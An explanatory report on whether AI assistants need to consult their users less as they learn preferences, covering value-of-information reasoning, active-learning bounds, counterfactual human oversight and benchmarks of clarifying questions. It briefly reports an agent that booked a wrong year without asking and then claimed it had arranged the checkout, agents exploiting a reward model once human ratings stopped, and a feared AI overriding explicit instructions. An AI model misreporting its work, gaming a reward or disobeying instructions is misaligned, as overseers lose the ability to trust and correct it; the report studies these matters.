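# Does an AI assistant need to consult its user less as it learns what the user wants?

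## The claim that consultation is needed mainly at the start

An AI assistant works on behalf of a principal, a term that writers on AI have taken from economics. The principal can be a person, a company or a government department. Sometimes the assistant won't know what its principal wants. It can then guess or ask, but asking takes up the principal's time and delays the work. According to one argument, the assistant will need to ask less over time because each answer teaches it something. An assistant that asks a great deal in its first weeks should therefore have little left to ask after a year. Consultation would then be front-loaded, meaning that most of it happens early and it later falls towards zero.

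### Intent alignment and the price of asking

The argument matters most for one approach to making AI safe. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the operator. Most people now call this intent alignment. It concerns only the AI's motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Learning about that preference would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned.

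An assistant can be aligned and still know little about what its principal wants, and Christiano expects it to handle that ignorance sensibly. Whether it asks if the principal prefers apples or oranges should depend on how much the choice matters to the principal, how confident the assistant already is, and how annoying the question would be. He adds that the assistant can also get this wrong, for example by misjudging when it may interrupt and so not asking a question it should have asked.

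"What the principal wants" is ambiguous, and Tallinn and Ngo interpret it narrowly in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. Their aligned delegate tries to do only what the principal intends, within the tasks the principal has handed over. They worry that an AI aiming at someone's ideal preferences might decide it understands those preferences better than the person does, and start to disobey explicit instructions. The narrow interpretation also makes consultation easier to think about, since people can usually say what they intend but often can't say what would be best for them.

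The time spent consulting matters because a rival system that pursues its own goal has no reason to ask anyone what they want. Suppose a decision takes a minute, an answer takes an hour to arrive, and the assistant sits idle while it waits. If it asks about one decision in ten, it averages seven minutes per decision, and the rival is seven times as fast for as long as the two compete. If it asks a hundred questions in total and then stops, the waiting adds under four seconds to each of its first 100,000 decisions. A real assistant could work on something else while it waited, so the gap would be smaller. Tallinn and Ngo expect such a speed advantage once AI systems make better strategic decisions than people do, and they already see a limited version of it in high-frequency trading. They think competitive advantage is the main reason anyone might build fully autonomous AI. A permanent delay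 from asking would add to that pressure, but a delay that ended after the first few months would add very little.

### Three kinds of consultation

Suppose a sales manager flies to see clients several times a month and has an assistant book her travel. Before her first trip to Chicago, the assistant asks whether she would rather arrive late the night before or catch the 6 a.m. flight. This is a clarifying question, asked before acting to find out what she wants. The assistant then asks permission to buy a $640 nonrefundable ticket, which is an approval request. After the trip, she writes, unprompted, that the hotel was across town from the client and that she wants to be within walking distance. This is a correction. All three count as consultation because each takes her attention.

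In practice, the kinds of consultation occur together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Claude itself classified the agent's stops, attributing 35% to offering the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarifying a vague request, and 11% to seeking approval or confirmation. In a matching sample of interruptions by users, the largest group, at 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections.

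A further 12% of the agent's stops were requests for credentials or access, which don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) treats these requests as a separate case. Under its scheme, an agent has to determine whether to clarify the intent, request missing support or permission, or decline because the task can't be done in the present setting. An assistant that needs the sales manager's passport number can't proceed without it, however well it knows her tastes.

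Learning reduces the need for some kinds of consultation more than others. Once she has said that she likes to arrive the night before, the assistant needn't ask again. But she may still want to be asked about the $640 fare, even if the assistant is already nearly certain she'll say yes, because it's her money. Her corrections should count as consultation too. Otherwise an assistant that never asks anything will seem to take up little of her time, even if she spends her evenings rebooking hotels.

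### Needing to ask and asking

An assistant needs to consult its user when the answer would improve what it does enough to justify the interruption. How often it actually asks depends on whether it notices the gap in its knowledge, so an overconfident assistant rarely asks even though it often needs to.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents judge when to ask for missing or unclear information. Annotators removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of a set of coding and database tasks, and the agents had a tool for asking a simulated human. With all the information in hand, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4–24%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. The drop is so steep partly by design,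 since an agent must fill every gap to pass a task. The models also date from early 2026.

Newer models still rarely ask questions, and when they do, they often ask about something the user has already said. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds requested the same 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, only two of the nine models asked a question in more than 5% of runs, GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Across all the tasks, the nine models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. In one failed travel booking, the user hadn't given the year. The agent booked for 2025 without asking, the passenger form failed, and the agent reported that it had arranged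 the checkout. A reader checking the log only for consultations would have thought the agent had worked well on its own.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol and doing simulated science tasks. In some runs, the agent's instructions lacked a rule it needed, such as which box a result belongs in, but it was free to ask. It failed 62 episodes that it had passed with the full instructions, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

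Making agents ask more questions does not necessarily improve their results. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted, average task completion on the simulated users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. This was partly because the simulated users' answers often added details that the task didn't contain. In one case, an agent asked which year was meant. All four users said 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

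Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven open-weight models either answer a multiple-choice question or accept a score penalty to consult an expert. At the largest penalty, a correct answer from the expert earned less than a wrong answer of the model's own, yet the models still consulted on between 20.8% and 94.1% of questions, depending on the model. They asked more when they were less confident, so the behavior isn't random, but raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% hardly changed how often they asked. The quiz had no user whose preferences mattered, so the result applies only loosely to assistants. It does suggest that how often a model asks can have little to do with what the answer is worth.

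A falling rate of questions therefore doesn't prove by itself that consultation is needed mainly at the start. If the sales manager's assistant asked ten questions in January and none in June, it may have learned her habits, or it may have started guessing. To tell which, someone has to check how often its choices matched what she wanted.

### Per decision, per task and in total

An assistant that really does need to ask less per task can still interrupt its user more often, because people hand over more work to an assistant they have come to rely on. Here are some invented figures for the sales manager, who starts by handing over single trips and a year later hands over whole client conferences.

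| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Decisions per task | 10 | 60 |
| Consultations per decision | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Consultations per task | 2 | 3 |
| Consultations in total | 10 | 30 |

The assistant now consults her a quarter as often per decision, but interrupts her three times as often overall. The total is the product of the first three rows, so it falls only if the rate per decision drops faster than the number of decisions grows. "Consultation rate" will mean the rate per decision unless otherwise noted. The principal's patience depends on the total, while the assistant's ability to compete with a rival that never asks depends on the rate per decision, which determines how much waiting each unit of work involves.

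Data from agents in use can support almost any view of where consultation is heading, depending on what is counted. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Across Claude Code's users, interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. With a similar increase in experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent run without approving each action rose from roughly 20% to more than 40%. Newcomers approve each step in advance, so they have little left to interrupt. Among individual actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different groups of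 people and count different events.

"The start" is also ambiguous. The claim concerns the start of a working relationship. Getting the consultation done at the start of a single task is much harder, because many questions don't occur to anyone until the work is under way. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of each database task and no way to explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore.

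### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano also gave an early form of the claim in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs a human judgment, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with some tiny probability, say 0.001%. A person receives the context and gives a verdict only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long after the system has acted. In every case, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. If a travel company's assistants made a million such decisions a year, people would judge about ten of them.

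People are slow and their time is expensive, so it helps to consult them on only a few cases. The overseer can then spend hours on each case, which may well produce better judgments than many hurried approvals. If the predictor is very good, any failure of the system is either a rare prediction error or a mistake that the human would have made too.

Christiano gives two reasons not to let the probability of consulting the overseers drop to zero. The overseers would forget their task, and the predictor needs examples to learn from. How many it needs depends on how much it can infer from everything else it knows. A system can infer from "Please be careful with those boxes" that the speaker would object to dropping them, even without examples of dropped boxes. A weak system may have to consult regularly. The proposal comes close to front-loading here, because the share of cases that a person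 must judge can fall as the system's understanding of people improves.

However, the two ideas differ in that the checks never stop under Christiano's scheme. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why. Training examples become outdated when the world changes, and they can contain coincidences that don't hold later. If a person might judge any decision, and the system can't predict which, then the judged cases can't differ systematically from the rest. Asking questions only in the first month doesn't provide that assurance for the twelfth. Christiano himself thought the strict version was overkill for most purposes.

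Tallinn and Ngo cite an experiment that supports continuing the checks. Researchers trained agents against a reward model, a program that learns to predict human ratings. Such models need surprisingly few ratings, but when people stopped providing new ones, the agents eventually found undesirable behavior that the model scored highly. This kind of training pushes agents hard toward any behavior the model overrates. An assistant that books flights is pushed much less toward exploiting errors in its estimate of what the user wants, so that estimate would probably become unreliable more slowly.

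The obvious danger is wrong predictions, as Christiano says in the project summary on the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). Random checks give little protection against rare mistakes. If the system errs in one decision out of 10,000 and a person checks one out of 100,000, the person will see one such error per billion decisions on average, so safety has to come almost entirely from accurate predictions.

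### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for front-loading rests on six premises, which the rest of the report tests in turn.

1. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If a single flight reaches Chicago before the meeting, the sales manager's taste in airlines is irrelevant.
2. Answers carry over to later decisions. What she says about Chicago has to tell the assistant something about Denver.
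3. What the assistant has learned stays true. A new baby at home could turn someone who always arrived the night before into someone who takes the 6 a.m. flight.
4. Later decisions resemble earlier ones. Fifty domestic trips are poor preparation for a visa application.
5. Stakes do not outrun learning, where the stakes are how much is lost when an action differs from what the principal wanted. A 2% doubt isn't worth raising over an airport sandwich, but it is over a $30,000 block of hotel rooms.
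6. Information is the only reason to ask. This fails if she wants to approve every large charge herself, including the ones she is certain to approve.

The first premise sets the test that a question has to pass, and the sixth rules out questions that would get around it. Under premises two to four, the number of useful questions falls, because each answer removes some and nothing restores them. The fifth keeps small remaining doubts from becoming worth asking about later.

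The claim rests on several premises, and the effect on the consultation rate depends on which one fails. If the assistant doesn't retain what it learns from each booking, the rate never falls. If the user's preferences change or new situations keep arising, the rate falls at first and then levels off at a point that depends on how often these changes occur. Rising stakes could push it back up. If some requests are for permission, they will continue however well the assistant knows the user, until the user waives them.

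## When a question is worth its cost

According to the first of the six premises, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Decision theorists quantify this as the value of information, which they compare with the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard.

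To work it out, the assistant needs a list of things the principal might want, with a probability for each. It scores each action by how good the result would be on average across that list, which is the action's expected utility. The best of these scores is what acting now is worth. The assistant then imagines asking. For each answer the principal might give, it revises its probabilities, picks the best action again and notes the new score. Finally, it averages the new scores, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and subtracts the score for acting now:

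VoI = Σ p(y) · U(y) − U₀

Here U₀ is the expected utility of the best action now, p(y) is the probability of answer y, and U(y) is the expected utility of the best action after hearing y. The assistant should ask if the result exceeds the cost of the question. If the same action would be best after every possible answer, the result is zero.

### A hotel booking

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who used it to argue that an assistant unsure of people's wishes has a reason to let them switch it off. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, and booking nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel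 is then worth 30 on average. If she says no, Rob books nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

The whole gain from asking comes from preventing bad bookings. Alice would say no 40% of the time, and those bookings would have left her 20 worse off on average, so the average gain is again 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Now suppose that Alice's answers about other hotels gradually narrow Rob's belief, while the average stays at 10.

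| Rob's belief | Chance Alice says no | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 33% | 10 | 13.33 | 3.33 |
| −10 to 30 | 25% | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a question costs 2, Rob should ask at the first two stages and stop at the third. There is still a one-in-four chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel, but an unwanted booking would cost her only 5 on average, so asking isn't worth it. This supports front-loading, because the assistant can stop asking before it is certain. But an assistant that stops at the right time will still make mistakes. If Alice complains about every unwanted booking, she'll correct Rob on about one booking in four.

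The value of asking depends less on the amount of uncertainty than on where the range of possible values lies. Neth works through a variant in which the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. This range is as wide as the original, but asking gains only 0.5 (40.5 against 40) because Alice will almost certainly say yes.

Neth also describes a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an assistant maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, free information can't make it worse off on average, because it can always go ahead with its original plan. For such an assistant, the only reason to stop asking is the cost. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions. Exact updating takes too much computation, and an assistant designed to give extra weight to the worst case may sometimes prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it.

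### Why reuse brings questions forward

Rob's question was about one hotel, but many answers are useful more than once. Suppose the sales manager's assistant wants to know how much extra she would pay for a hotel within walking distance of the client. She has a typical figure, but her answers vary around it, perhaps $40 one day and $70 another. If the assistant averages n answers, the squared error of its estimate will be about σ²/n, where σ measures how much her answers vary. Say that each later decision loses S times that squared error, that there are N such decisions, and that each answer costs c. The total cost of mistakes and questions is then

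N · S · σ²/n + c · n

The first part shrinks as the assistant asks more, and the second part grows. The total is smallest at

n = σ√(SN/c)

If σ, S and c are all 1, the assistant should ask 10 questions when it has 100 decisions to make, and 100 questions when it has 10,000. The consultation rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 questions per decision, and the combined cost of questions and mistakes falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per decision.

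Timing matters too, because an answer helps only with the decisions that come after it. With 100 decisions ahead, the tenth answer saves about 1.11 in total, slightly more than the question costs. If the assistant waits until halfway through to ask that question, the answer saves only 0.56, which is less than the question costs. So the assistant should ask all ten questions as early as it can, even though some would not seem worth asking if it considered only the next booking. On that booking alone, the tenth answer saves about 1% of what the question costs.

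Statisticians have known this result for a long time. *Second Order Approximation to the Risk of a Sequential Procedure*, a paper in the *Annals of Statistics*, starts from the same formula, with a single constant in place of SN/c. It adds that if σ is unknown, no number of observations fixed in advance does as well, so it studies a rule for deciding when to stop as the data come in. An assistant with a new principal likewise can't know in its first week how consistent her answers will be, so it has to keep checking whether another question is worthwhile.

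Designers of clinical trials face a similar problem. A trial takes money and time, but its results benefit later patients. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* describes many proposals to base a trial's size on the number of those patients, sometimes called the patient horizon. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best size grows roughly with the square root of the patient population. In its worked example, however, when that population is below 3,000, it is best to run no trial and decide based on what doctors already believe.

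An assistant also starts with some knowledge. If its knowledge of business travelers in general is as useful as m answers from the sales manager, it needs m fewer answers from her. With m at 20 and the other values as before, it should ask no questions if it has 100 decisions ahead and 80 if it has 10,000. Someone booking a single trip for a stranger should mostly guess, while an assistant that will stay for years should ask a lot in its first weeks.

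All of this assumes that her typical figure stays the same, that the later decisions depend on it, and that the stakes don't grow (the best number of questions rises with the square root of S). The assistant also has to forecast N. If the sales manager changes jobs after a month, most of the early questions will have wasted her time.

### Language models that apply the rule

Dong and colleagues built an assistant that applies the rule using a language model's estimates. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates answers to several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and estimates how much each question would improve its choice. The researchers tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient from a list of 15 diseases, picking a flight, and shopping from requests with details removed. They compared it with asking a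 fixed number of questions, instructing the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 scored as well with about 1.5 questions as with a fixed four.

Two examples show how the value of asking another question differs from the model's confidence in its answer. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, while each question carried the same penalty in both games. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. A 90% confidence threshold would have taken 17 questions. In the medical game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method asked 13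 and got it right.

The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while asking nothing scored 0. A correct calculation shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, since that is one of the options it compares. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were presumably too high. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

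*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar system called REVOIR, which also takes into account that the user may correct a mistake afterwards. One test used cooking tasks, such as making an omelet for breakfast, for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. All the methods in the table ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and the ranges cover two groups of simulated users.

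| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of users' preferences | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Told every preference in advance | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. But its best results depended on examples of what users tend to want, which helped more than the 20 extra questions from the model that always asked.

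It is also odd that REVOIR stopped at two questions, because it was still getting four preferences in ten wrong and the test deducts only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. One possible reason is that REVOIR, like Dong and colleagues' method, looks only one question ahead. It calculates the value of asking one question and then acting, so it can miss a question that helps only in combination with another.

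*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant planning shared rides with two vehicles. Its records omit a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. If the assistant knows only the records, learning the rule doesn't help, because the same plan is best with or without it. But once the assistant knows the day's other changes, not knowing the rule can reduce the plan's value by 14%. Learning that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, on the other hand, helps a great deal when the assistant knows only the records, and hardly at all when it knows everything else.

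The Dong and REVOIR studies both count questions within a single task. They support the first premise, since an assistant that estimates what an answer is worth can skip many questions. They don't test whether an answer saves a question months later. The flight task comes closest, because the assistant sees five of the user's past choices before it starts, but the researchers didn't measure whether it asked fewer questions as that history grew.

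### What models do without the rule

Language models don't seem to make this calculation on their own. Tang and colleagues wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and used optimization software to work out which missing facts would change the best plan. They paired many of these facts with lookalikes that wouldn't change it. In the shared-ride task, for instance, vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 makes no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalikes. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Its plans across the 43 tasks were close to the best possible when it had all the facts, so its difficulty was in knowing what to ask.

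More reasoning doesn't fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave models ambiguous factual questions and let them ask what the user meant. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4 mini asked fewer questions as its reasoning effort rose, and very few above the low setting. Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers suspect that the extra reasoning went into writing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. Questions can therefore become rarer just because the user switched to a model that reasons for longer, and they can also become rarer within one conversation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the shortfall grew as the dialogue went on.

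A model can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering several interpretations in one answer. When the researchers asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions. With some reasoning turned on, its direct answers of this kind scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalize length. An assistant that books hotels can only cover several options this way while cancellation is free.

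### Acting first and being corrected

If the user can easily correct a mistake, it may be better to act without asking first. REVOIR takes this into account, and in the factual-question test it asked much less when users could correct its answers. Here are two of the settings for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They differ in how many words the user will read and write before the messages count as a burden.

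| | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Total with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest word allowance | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Largest word allowance | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

With the largest allowance, the number of questions fell by 54%, but consultations fell by only 31%. With the smallest allowance, the assistant asked roughly half as many questions, but the user had to step in slightly more often than before.

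Corrections were also less of a burden than usual in this test. A short one was no burden on the user at all, and a wrong first answer did no harm as long as a good one followed. That's reasonable for trivia or a draft itinerary, but not for the sales manager, who finds out that the hotel is across town when she gets there.

Real people also give less helpful corrections than simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. Some mistakes get no correction at all. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed people 18 answers that their simulated user had rejected, the people would have accepted 10, six of which conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that relies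 on corrections could therefore learn more slowly than these experiments suggest, and mistake silence for approval.

### Guessing from what most people want

An assistant can also ask less by assuming that its user is like everyone else. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan study which users this assumption hurts. In their model, users fall into two groups with opposite tastes on a set of yes-or-no choices, though each user differs from their group on a few of them. The assistant knows how common each group is, but not which one its user belongs to. It can ask about as many choices as it likes and has to guess the rest.

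Suppose a trip involves ten choices, and asking the traveler a question is as bad as one wrong guess. Nine in ten travelers belong to the larger group, and people depart from their group's taste on one choice in ten. If the assistant asks nothing and always guesses the larger group's taste, it gets 1.8 choices wrong on average. Asking one question would reduce that only to 1.62, which isn't enough to justify the question, and asking more isn't worthwhile either. The best policy on average is therefore to ask nothing, which results in an average of one wrong choice per trip for travelers from the larger group and nine for those from the smaller group.

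Park and colleagues also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the best average result. As the researchers put more weight on the people who fared worst, the best number rose to nine, and then to all ten. The average result didn't begin to improve until the third question, so an assistant that looked only one question ahead would have asked none.

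REVOIR's examples of users' preferences may carry the same risk. They raised its average score without adding questions, but an average can rise even if the assistant serves a few people badly.

The problem is smaller when the assistant can reuse the answers. If the same ten choices come up on every trip, asking two questions at the start cuts the average number of mistakes from 1.8 per trip to about 0.98, and by the third trip the mistakes avoided outweigh the trouble of asking. An assistant that weighs each trip separately would never ask those questions, and it would keep getting nine in ten choices wrong for the unusual traveler until she corrected it.

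## How many questions it takes to learn a fixed preference

The second premise is that answers carry over to later decisions. How many later decisions an answer informs depends on which preferences the assistant considers possible. Suppose for now that the sales manager's preferences never change. Learning theorists who study active learning have worked out how many questions it would take to learn them. An active learner chooses which cases to ask about, while a passive learner gets answers about cases that come up at random.

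### Halving the range

Suppose the highest nightly rate the sales manager will accept is somewhere between $100 and $500. The assistant first asks whether she would accept $300. If she says yes, her limit is between $300 and $500, so the assistant asks about $400 next. Each answer halves the range, and after seven questions it is about $3 wide, less than 1% of its original width.

An assistant that only hears her verdicts on hotels at random prices learns much more slowly. If she has accepted $280, the assistant learns nothing from hearing that she would also accept $150. Only prices near her limit help, and about one random price in 100 falls within any given $4 band, so the assistant needs on the order of 100 verdicts. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the general rule for this kind of problem. To reduce the error to ε, a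 passive learner, which doesn't choose its questions, needs about 1/ε answers, while an active learner, which does, needs about log(1/ε). Making the estimate ten times more precise therefore takes an active assistant three or four more questions and a passive one about 900 more verdicts.

This favors front-loading the questions even more than the earlier hotel example did, where her answers varied from day to day. In that example, a hundred times as many future decisions justified ten times as many questions. If every answer reliably halves the error, the same increase justifies only three or four additional questions.

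An assistant that waits for corrections is closer to the passive learner. It picks hotels that should suit her, and those are rarely the ones that would reveal her exact limit.

### Where the saving disappears

Halving works because every answer about a price rules out many possible limits at once. Suppose instead that the sales manager won't travel during one week of the year, and the assistant doesn't know which. If it asks about the first week of March and she says that's fine, it has ruled out only one week of 52. Finding the week she won't travel takes about 26 questions on average, whatever order it asks in.

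Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that if N possible rules each differ from a default rule on their own separate set of exceptions, a learner may need N answers to tell them apart, however it chooses its questions. If each set of exceptions covers 1% of cases, the learner may need about 100 questions, roughly as many as a passive learner. Larger sets take far fewer questions to find. If the user refuses to travel for an unbroken quarter of the year, the assistant needs about four questions about random dates to find one she refuses. It can then find the start and end of the period by repeatedly halving the range of dates left to check.

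Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the star number. Consider a starting rule and a set of cases such that, for each case, another possible rule gives a different answer on that case and the same answers on the rest. The star number is the size of the largest such set for any starting rule. If it is finite, the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε). If it is infinite, the worst case takes about 1/ε questions.

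| What the assistant has to learn | Star number | Growth in questions, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable price | 2 | log(1/ε) |
| Unbroken period without travel, at least a tenth of the year | 20 to 22 | log(1/ε) |
| Unbroken period without travel, any length | infinite | 1/ε |
| How price trades off against walking distance | infinite | 1/ε |

The last row describes an ordinary preference, the sales manager's willingness to pay more for a hotel closer to the client. The assistant has to find the line between the hotels she accepts and the ones she rejects. Wang and Dughmi point out that the difficulty here comes from asking only about cases that exist. If the assistant can invent hotels to ask about, the number of questions drops back to about log(1/ε). Inventing cases doesn't help with the missing week, because each answer there still rules out only one possibility. They also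 mention an old objection to invented questions, that people may find them unnatural or hard to interpret. The sales manager can probably say whether she would pay $287 to be half a mile away, but she may struggle if the made-up hotel varies in ten respects at once.

Preferences that depend on more features take more questions to learn, even when the cases are evenly spread and the answers are consistent. Dasgupta cites a result that, under these conditions, the number of answers that suffices to learn a rule weighing d features against each other grows as d · log(d/ε), where ε is the tolerated error rate. This is slightly faster than the number of features grows.

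These bounds count yes-or-no verdicts on particular cases. An assistant that can talk could find the missing week by asking, "Are there any weeks when you can't travel?" That one question could replace the 26, but the assistant has to think of asking it, and she has to remember the exception when asked.

Rare exceptions also do little damage if all mistakes are equally bad. An exception that covers 1% of trips can spoil at most 1% of them, so by the test in the first premise, finding it may not be worth 100 questions. This argument fails if a single mistake can be irreparable, as with a severe allergy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell have studied irreparable mistakes.

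### Inconsistent answers

People also contradict themselves, and the effect depends on the pattern of their errors. If the sales manager follows a simple rule but misspeaks at random in a fraction β of her answers, Hanneke and Yang's bounds rise by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)². This factor is roughly 1.6 if she misspeaks one time in ten and 25 if she misspeaks four times in ten. For preferences with a finite star number, choosing the questions still provides most of the saving it would if she made no errors.

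The assistant needs more questions if no rule it can consider fits all her answers. Suppose the best available rule would still mispredict a fraction ν of them, and the assistant wants its error rate to be within ε of that. Ignoring constants, an active learner needs at least ν²/ε² answers and a passive one about ν/ε². With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, an active learner needs at least 100 answers and a passive one about 1,000. With ε at 0.1%, those figures rise to 10,000 and 100,000. Ten times the precision now takes a hundred times as many questions, whereas with halving it took only three or four more.

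Choosing the questions still helps. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* settled a question that had been open for two decades, proving that the main term in the number of questions needed is always smaller for an active learner, by a factor proportional to ν. But an assistant in this position should expect to learn its user's preferences only roughly and accept some mistakes, because learning them more precisely would take too many questions.

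### An assistant that learns on the job

So far the assistant has asked its questions, settled on a rule and stopped, but a working assistant keeps facing new situations, which its own actions help shape. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed a learner for this setting in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It tries to act as a particular person would, and at any step it can hand the decision to that person, whom they call the demonstrator. Other work on asking for help calls this person the mentor.

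The learner starts with a list of models of the mentor. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a weight that reflects how plausible it is. At every step, the learner does the following:

1. It updates the weights using the choices the mentor has made so far. Its own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and makes a shortlist. A model stays on if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer picks.
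3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it.
4. It takes each action with that probability. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks the mentor with whatever is left over.

Suppose two models of the sales manager are on the shortlist, and they disagree about how often she picks a hotel downtown.

| | Downtown | Airport | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
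| First model | 70% | 30% | |
| Second model | 50% | 50% | |
| What the assistant does | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If the two models had each assigned probabilities of 70% and 30%, the assistant would never ask, even though it couldn't predict her next choice. It asks because the models' probabilities differ, so a person who likes variety won't be asked questions forever. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, Cohen and colleagues summarize the rule as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities.

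Taking the lowest probability also makes the assistant cautious. As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the assistant is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be to take it. If she would never book a hostel, the assistant never books one on its own. The chance that the true model stays on the shortlist forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's initial weight.

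Their main result about questions concerns θₜ, the probability of asking at step t:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

E is the expected value and |A| is the number of possible actions. The right-hand side is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink. If it stayed above 1% forever, every step would add at least a millionth to the sum, and the sum would eventually exceed any limit.

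### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. For each client, the mentor decides whether the recommended restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. The clients like variety, so for each client and feature she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve pairs of client and feature, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentors. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match the right probabilities. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without it.

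Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the assistant asked 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run, and no client quit. It asked a question in about 1.5% of all steps. A client wants a restaurant in only about three out of eight steps, so the assistant asked a question for roughly 4% of requests.

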